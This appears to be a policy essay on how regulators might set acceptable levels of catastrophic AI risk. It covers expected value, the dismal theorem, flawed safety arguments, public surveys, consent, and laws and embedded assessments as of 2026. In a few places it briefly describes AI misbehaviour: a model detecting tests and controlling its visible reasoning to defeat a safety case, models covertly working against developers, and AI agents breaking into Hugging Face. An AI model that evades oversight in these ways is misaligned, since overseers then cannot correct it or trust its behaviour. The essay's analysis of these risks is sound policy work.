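Giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents also avoids a fault in FN limits. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) illustrates the fault with two systems. One has an accident that kills 10 people once in 10 years, and the other has an accident that kills 100 once in 100 years. Each is exactly at a limit of 1 ÷ *N*. Together they should be exactly at a combined limit of 2 ÷ *N*, but they reach only 55% of it. The result therefore depends on whether the regulator assesses the systems separately or together. AI developers could exploit this, since they can describe the same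 model as one system or as hundreds of products. Evans and Verlander preferred to minimise the expected harm from accidents, giving large accidents whatever weight the regulator chooses.

### Expected value and tiny probabilities

The simplest way to extend this reasoning to the worst outcomes is to keep multiplying probability by the number of deaths. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would cause 8,000 deaths on average. A regulator who always chooses the option with the fewest expected deaths should save the most lives over many decisions. This method also makes it harder to ignore a danger just because it is unlikely.

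Multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the lives it would cost becomes unreliable when the probability is too small to estimate. If an extinction would prevent 10<sup>20</sup> future lives, a 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of it would count as 100,000 lives lost. Nobody could tell that chance apart from 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, which would count as almost none. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger demands a wallet and threatens to harm an astronomical number of people if refused. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the mugger can always name enough victims to outweigh the doubt.

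*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) accepts that this is a problem in principle but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) gave 0.38%. They gave chances of 12% and about 2%, respectively, that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded.

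All these forecasts predate the current generation of AI agents. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates also differ by a factor of about eight, even after the two groups spent months exchanging arguments. But even the lower estimate, 0.38%, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, so the danger isn't negligible. The figures are of limited use to a regulator assessing one model, because they cover all AI for the rest of the century and nobody knows how much of that risk to assign to a particular release.

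*Big Bang, Low Bar* also objects to waiting for better numbers. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When doing nothing is itself a choice, decision-makers have to use the rough estimates they have.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some dangers the expected loss may not even be finite. Economists call this result the dismal theorem. He used climate change as his main example, and the argument has four steps:

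1. Losing a given amount hurts more as people get poorer. In many economic models, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.
2. The worst losses depend on something that scientists know only roughly, such as how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles.
3. Experience can't rule out extreme values, because nobody has observed such conditions. The probabilities therefore have a "fat tail", which means that they shrink slowly as outcomes get worse. From 22 studies, Weitzman estimated a 5% chance of more than 7°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 10°C.
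4. If losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink, each more extreme outcome adds more to the expected loss than the last, and the total has no limit.

Weitzman made the total finite by putting a value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much as HSE puts a value on preventing one death. The recommended policy then depends heavily on that value, which he presumed was very large.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, showed in a simplified version how much depends on the assumptions. Let *c* be the consumption left after a disaster. Near zero, its probability density is proportional to *c*<sup>*k*</sup>, and the welfare loss is proportional to *c*<sup>1−*α*</sup>. A lower *k* means a fatter tail, and here a higher *α* means a stronger aversion to risk. The expected loss is finite only if:

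*k* + 2 − *α* > 0

With *k* = 1 and *α* = 3.5, it is infinite. Each time *c* falls to a tenth of its value, the loss becomes about 316 times as bad but only 100 times less likely. With *k* = 1.5 and *α* = 2.5, the loss becomes 32 times as bad and 316 times less likely, so the rarest disasters hardly matter. A fat tail alone therefore does not produce Weitzman's result.

Nordhaus also thought it unrealistic that welfare could fall without limit. A society that believed it could would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. He looked at past collapses in consumption and found that the tail of their distribution did not seem fat enough for the theorem to apply. He also pointed out that the theorem leaves out policy. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect the decision, however terrible they were.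 He concluded that no danger had been found to fit the theorem, but that people should watch for others that might.

His historical evidence is less reassuring about AI, because past wars and depressions did not involve machines that could act without people. His objection to unlimited losses is stronger. If a regulator counts only people now alive, the largest possible loss is about 8 billion deaths, which can dominate a calculation without making it meaningless. Including future generations raises the limit by an unknown amount and brings back the problem of tiny probabilities.

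Many people seem not to give future generations much weight. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes a study that asked members of the public to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between killing 80% and killing everyone was greater than the difference between killing nobody and killing 80%. A regulator therefore can't assume the public thinks extinction is worse than its death toll. The answers don't show whether it is worse, because the researchers suggest that people may focus on the immediate victims.

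### Ruin and repeated risks

Some people reject weighing extinction against benefits, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits or recover from the loss. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that triples the money nine times out of ten and loses it all otherwise. The average return is 2.7 times the stake, so a gambler maximising expected value would play every round. After 20 rounds, though, the gambler has only a 12% chance of having any money left.

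HSE accepts a version of this view. It criticises pure cost-benefit rules because society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood". But a ban on every possible route to extinction would be impossible to follow, because refusing to act can also be fatal. For example, delaying AI development could leave humanity without a defence against a pandemic, and the people Bostrom counts in his case for an earlier launch would keep dying of old age.

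The gambler's example supports a limit on total risk better than it supports a ban. If humanity accepted at most a 1% chance of man-made extinction per century, it could allow a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year from all sources combined. Even that would exceed the highest natural extinction rate compatible with how long humans have survived.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones treats the risk of extinction as something people can trade against higher incomes. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep the gains. People value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption.

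If *g* is the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk and *v* the value of life relative to consumption, society should continue as long as:

*g* > *δ* × *v*

At the start, *δ* × *v* is 6%, so 10% growth is worth the risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so *v* rises. They should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

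| *γ* | Years of using AI | Consumption when society stops | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With *γ* = 1, a 10% rise in income is as valuable to a millionaire as to a poor person, and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, compared with 4% when *γ* = 2. Economists don't agree on how to choose between these values, so a regulator can't use the model to set a limit. The model does provide a simple condition for refusing to start. With 10% growth and *v* = 6, a yearly risk above about 1.7% is too high for any *γ*.

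Jones also finds that people would accept much larger risks if AI made them live longer, because extra years don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption. Like Bostrom's calculation, the simple model leaves out future generations. The growth rate and the risk are assumptions, and the result could change completely if, for example, only a few people received the extra income.

### Errors in the safety argument

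All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that a very low estimate is often less informative than it looks. An expert who calculates a one-in-a-billion risk has calculated the risk on the condition that the argument contains no serious mistake. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

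P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 1 million for the last part of the formula. The true risk is then about a thousand times the expert's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

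Serious mistakes in research are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The mistake can be in the calculation, as when a Mars spacecraft was lost because two teams used different units. It can be in the model, as in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers overlooked a reaction. Or it can be in the underlying theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was at most 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity helped keep it warm.

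The safety case for an American particle collider estimated a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year that it would create a dangerous form of matter. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The collider had been running for five years when Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed a real flaw. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected the argument and still found a very low risk.

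A physicist mentioned in a talk that the probability of disaster from the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, was below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far greater than the estimate itself. Ord and colleagues calculated that, even if CERN's safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to meet a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

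Ord and colleagues argue that this doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Their own argument could be flawed too, but even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in 10 million.

Using several independent arguments can reduce the problem. CERN's physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate. They also argued that black holes able to survive would probably have an electric charge, making them easier to rule out using natural evidence, and that the survival of dense stars excluded the remaining dangerous kinds. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million.

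AI developers will find that kind of independence hard to achieve. A safety case might combine test results, a monitoring system and an analysis of the model's reasoning, but a model that recognises tests and controls its written reasoning could defeat all three at once. If the case has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 1% chance of human extinction, the risk is at least 1 in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths. Calculations within the safety case cannot lower that figure, so a developer could not credibly claim that the risk of an AI catastrophe meets a limit as strict as aviation's one in a billion.

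The correction matters much less when the original estimate is high. If the operator's analysis of the faulty update has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the true chance is 1 in 100 if it is wrong, the estimate rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.1 in 1,000.

### How companies describe the risk

AI companies mostly describe the remaining risk of catastrophe in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a web page that logs changes to the policy, said in February 2026 that the company's new Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". In the first report, Anthropic judged the risks to be low. OpenAI gave no figure for the remaining risk when it released Astra.

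A "low" chance of extinction could mean 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to 8 million expected deaths, or 1 in a million, which corresponds to 8,000. Koessler and colleagues note that limits expressed in words, such as proceeding only if the risk is low, seem to be very uncommon in regulation. But a company may have no sound basis for a precise figure. When Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Readers would learn more from a broad band of the kind Wisakanto and colleagues recommend, given with the main reasons for the uncertainty, than from a single word.

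### Compare, rank or set a separate limit

A regulator can compare a catastrophe with ordinary deaths when the possible loss has a clear upper bound and its probability can be roughly estimated. The faulty update meets both conditions. The regulator can state how much extra weight it gives to deaths in a large accident, and anyone can check whether a different weight would change the answer. This approach counts the 35 lives the agent saves each year, which an FN limit ignores.

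Extinction meets neither condition well. Analysts who disagree widely about the size of the risk may still agree on which safeguards would reduce it most. But they can't decide whether to release a model from that ranking alone, because even the best available safeguard may leave too much risk.

That decision needs a separate limit on catastrophic risk, which ordinary benefits can't offset. The limit should cover the combined risk from all models, and developers' estimates should include the chance that their safety arguments are wrong. As with other numerical limits, a developer can meet this one with an optimistic estimate. Regulators could partly avoid this by also requiring specific precautions, such as staged releases and the ability to shut a system down. For AI systems that could plausibly cause extinction, using both a limit and required precautions is more defensible than adding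 the risk to an average. But a very strict limit could also block systems that would have prevented other disasters.

Better evidence could justify relying on comparison more often. One test comes from Nordhaus's example of building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners first ignore earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years, then include those that occur once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. If the safe distance from the fault settles at 100 metres, they can compare costs and benefits in the usual way. If it keeps growing, the answer depends on the rarest events. A regulator could likewise include rarer and rarer AI accidents and see whether the decision to approve a system stops changing.

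Smaller accidents can also test the estimates, as Ord and colleagues suggest. Suppose a risk model predicts that AI agents will harm outsiders once a year and cause a disaster once in 1,000 years. If they harm outsiders ten times in the first year, the estimate for disasters is probably too low as well. If several years of incidents match the predictions and independent teams arrive at similar figures for the same systems, the regulator has some reason to trust the estimate for disasters. That estimate could still omit a catastrophe with an entirely different cause.

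## Who chooses the reference point and who bears the risk

Somebody has to set the limit on catastrophic risk and decide how much extra weight deaths in a large accident should get. A regulator could base these decisions on the risks people have accepted in the past or say they would accept. Another view is that people have a right to refuse risks that others impose on them, even if the average person would accept those risks.

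### Reading acceptable risk from past behaviour

Chauncey Starr took the first approach in his 1969 article *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He assumed that trial and error had led society to a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities, so accident records would show how much risk people accept. Economists call this method *revealed preference*.

For each activity, Starr estimated the chance of death per hour of exposure. He then put a money value on the benefit. For activities people choose, such as skiing, he used what participants spent. For activities they can't easily avoid, such as using electricity, he used what the activity added to their income. Comparing the two, he found three patterns:

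- People accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with similar benefits.
- The accepted risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as beneficial can be eight times as dangerous.
- The death rate from disease seems to serve as a yardstick for voluntary risks, since the risk of dying in most sports is close to it.

An involuntary risk 1,000 times smaller than HSE's background death rate of 1 in 100 a year would be 1 in 100,000 a year, which happens to be the MEM limit.

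Starr also used the method to judge nuclear power. He estimated that conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt power station. He treated that as the death rate society had agreed to accept in exchange for electricity, and used it as a criterion for nuclear plants. He acknowledged that a fuller analysis would have to include disabilities and other losses.

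By the same reasoning, 100 deaths a year would be acceptable for health advice because the public has tolerated the telephone service. But, as with GAMAB, callers may not have known the risk or had an alternative.

### Asking people instead

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested Starr's assumption by surveying 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. Participants judged how risky and beneficial each one was, and what level of risk would be acceptable. The survey also covered nine qualities of each risk, such as whether people take it voluntarily, how new it is and how much they dread it.

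If society had already balanced risks against benefits, the riskier activities should have seemed more beneficial. The answers showed little sign of this, and participants generally considered current risks too high. Risk rose with benefit only after the researchers adjusted each activity's risk to the level participants would accept. The nine qualities reduced to two dimensions. One separated new, involuntary and poorly understood risks from familiar ones, and the other reflected how likely an accident was to be fatal. Together they helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit.

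This is good evidence that people can live with a risk without finding it acceptable, but weaker evidence about what level they would accept. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and people can demand more safety in a survey without giving anything up. A driver may tell a researcher that cars should be far safer, then buy an old one to save money.

*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Fischhoff, Slovic and three co-authors, argues that people accept options with their attached risks, not risks in isolation. The health-advice agent's 65 deaths a year might be acceptable if the only alternative causes 100, but unacceptable if alert nurses could provide the same service for the same money with 50. On this view, neither accident records nor surveys can produce one number that suits every decision.

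### How much safer than people

Surveys about self-driving cars ask people to judge a machine against a human alternative. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk, in some scenarios with human drivers and in others with self-driving cars. To be as acceptable as human-driven cars, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe. About half the respondents wanted a risk a hundred times lower than today's.

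Four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% less risk. Waymo's cars, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, would meet that standard if injury crashes are a fair guide to overall risk. They would fall far short of a hundredfold reduction.

In *How safe is safe enough? Psychological mechanisms underlying extreme safety demands for self-driving cars*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) report three studies, with 4,566 participants, that point to two reasons for such demands. People tend to distrust even algorithms that perform well, and most drivers believe they are safer than average. A driver who thinks her own risk is half the average will see a car that is 30% safer than average as more dangerous than her own driving.

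A regulator should treat these two reasons differently. Most drivers who think they are unusually safe are overestimating themselves, and a standard based on that mistake could keep safer cars off the road for years. Reluctance to let a machine make life-and-death decisions may be a preference that deserves some weight, at least when people are choosing for themselves. Drivers' overconfidence can't explain what pedestrians want, since a pedestrian gives up no control when a computer replaces somebody else at the wheel.

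### What people would accept from advanced AI

The public's stated standard for advanced AI is stricter still. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

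That last answer conflicts sharply with Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence early. In his simplest calculation, 20 extra years of life would justify a risk of up to 33%. The respondents may have cared about future generations, whom he leaves out, or disliked gambling with everyone's lives. They may also have doubted that anyone could deliver the benefits.

Noetel calculates that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the aviation standard people expect, and compares this to five airliners crashing every day, which would kill about 600,000 people a year. AI isn't killing that many people now, so the figure has to be an average that spreads a possible catastrophe over many years. Averaging this way equates a small chance of an enormous disaster with a steady stream of accidents. Wanting AI to be as safe as flying also doesn't settle which unit to measure its risk in.

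American polls are less specific about numbers but show more clearly who people think should set the standard. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

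The wording of a question can change such results considerably. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of views on AI. Many people chose a neutral answer when they could, including 37% in a Pew Research Center survey, but all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones. Surveys like these are reliable enough to show that the public wants caution, but a regulator can't use them to decide whether the limit should be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

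More detailed survey questions might help. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) describes a survey that gave people a plausible scenario in which AI helps resolve legal conflicts, then asked them to rate how acceptable the risk was and explain the trade-off they had made. A regulator can use the explanations to tell factual mistakes from differences in values.

### When the average improves and some people lose

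Everyone in a survey about self-driving cars might be thinking of the passenger seat. Suppose a city replaces its human drivers with automated cars that brake gently to protect the people inside:

| Group | Deaths a year with human drivers | Deaths a year with automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 80 | 35 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 65 |

The cars save 35 lives a year and have a positive risk balance. But pedestrian deaths rise by half, and some of those pedestrians are children or people who can't afford to ride in the cars. The system has shifted risk from people who benefit to people who may gain nothing, and the total doesn't show this. Waymo's record shows no such shift, which anyone can check because the company publishes separate figures for pedestrians.

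The health-advice agent could shift risk in the same way. Suppose 1 million of its 10 million users speak little English, and their deaths rise from 10 a year under the telephone service to 20 with the agent. Deaths among the other 9 million fall from 90 to 45. The total is still 65, but the risk to users who speak little English has doubled.

On the aggregate view, the regulator should approve both systems, because refusing them would let 35 more people die each year. The people those systems would save have as much claim to protection as the people they would endanger, even though nobody can name them in advance. *Risk within reason*, by the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, supports this view. It argues that society gives too much weight to unlikely but memorable dangers, to harm caused by acting rather than by failing to act, and to the hard-to-estimate risks of new technologies.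 Meanwhile, society neglects ordinary killers such as cars and diet. Huber, in *Exorcists versus Gatekeepers*, argued in 1983 that American safety regulation often worsened the hazards it was supposed to prevent.

A defender of the consent view replies that the pedestrians never agreed to this exchange, whereas the passengers chose the cars and benefit from them, and that saving passengers' lives doesn't compensate a pedestrian who is killed. Starr's data fit this view to some extent, since people put up with much less risk when they haven't chosen it. HSE's upper limit on risk is likewise stricter for the public than for workers.

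If every individual had a veto, though, no city could have roads. Human drivers also endanger pedestrians without their consent, so keeping the old system imposes a risk too. A more workable version of the consent view protects groups rather than individuals. It would forbid a system from increasing the risk to a group that gains nothing from it, unless the increase is very small or the group agrees through some fair process.

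Looking at each group separately often reveals an option that both sides should prefer. If the health authority kept the telephone line for the million users who speak little English, their deaths would stay at 10 and the total would fall from 65 to 55. The manufacturer of the automated cars might be able to make them brake harder for pedestrians. The two views conflict only after the operator has tried such changes. The aggregate view is then more persuasive when the transferred risk is small and the gain is large, and much less persuasive when the same people lose each time.

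The health authority can keep a telephone line open for people who distrust its agent, but if a company builds superintelligence, no one can opt out of the extinction risk. People could consent to that risk only through political institutions, but the Australians in Noetel's survey have no vote in the countries where the leading developers work.

### Who decides today

AI companies make most of these decisions. Under Measure 4.1 of the EU's code of practice, each developer writes and justifies its own acceptance criteria, and the AI Office reviews them. At Anthropic, a decision that depends heavily on marginal risk also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted affected groups to have a say in what counts as reasonable, but neither procedure guarantees them one.

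Some companies haven't stated how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because readers have to infer the tolerance from the company's capability thresholds. It recommends that companies state a limit for each type of danger, ideally as a probability and a severity. Stating these limits would at least let the public object to them.

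California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The law makes the company's own criteria binding but does not set how strict they must be. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

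New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. The final version dropped this ban, which would have let courts rule on whether a model was safe enough, although they would still have had to choose what to compare the model with.

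The US government has become more involved since June 2026, when an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give it access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

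In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which reference point officials use, if any. Officials may know about threats that they can't safely disclose, which is a good reason to keep some test results secret. But that doesn't justify keeping the acceptance criterion secret, since aviation's limit of one in a billion doesn't help terrorists.

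### Assessors inside the companies

Outside experts have also begun to check developers' safety work from inside. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations on 16 November:

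| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

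These assignments are about facts. One of the four claims that Apollo will test is that training "did not incentivize subversion" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo could conclude that the claim is false, but its assignment doesn't include deciding how much risk of subversion would be acceptable. Similarly, an accountant checks a company's books but doesn't decide whether it should take on more debt. This division of labour is sensible if somebody else who is accountable to the public decides how much risk is acceptable, but at present OpenAI decides that.

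The assessors' access is also limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a first stage of six weeks and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment for the work, which removes one reason to be lenient toward OpenAI.

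Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this is far less than chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She argued that employees tell outsiders what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff the company hasn't already approved.

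In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising serious concerns. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, gives outsiders a smaller role. It says a developer's own teams assess the risks, and third parties may complement their work where appropriate.

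The assessors can publish their conclusions, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also call for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. Apollo's terms don't allow OpenAI to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce can explain how any restrictions affected their conclusions.

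Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. But unreleased models can also endanger outsiders. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of a research model, and a company in Hugging Face's position would have no right to see those findings.
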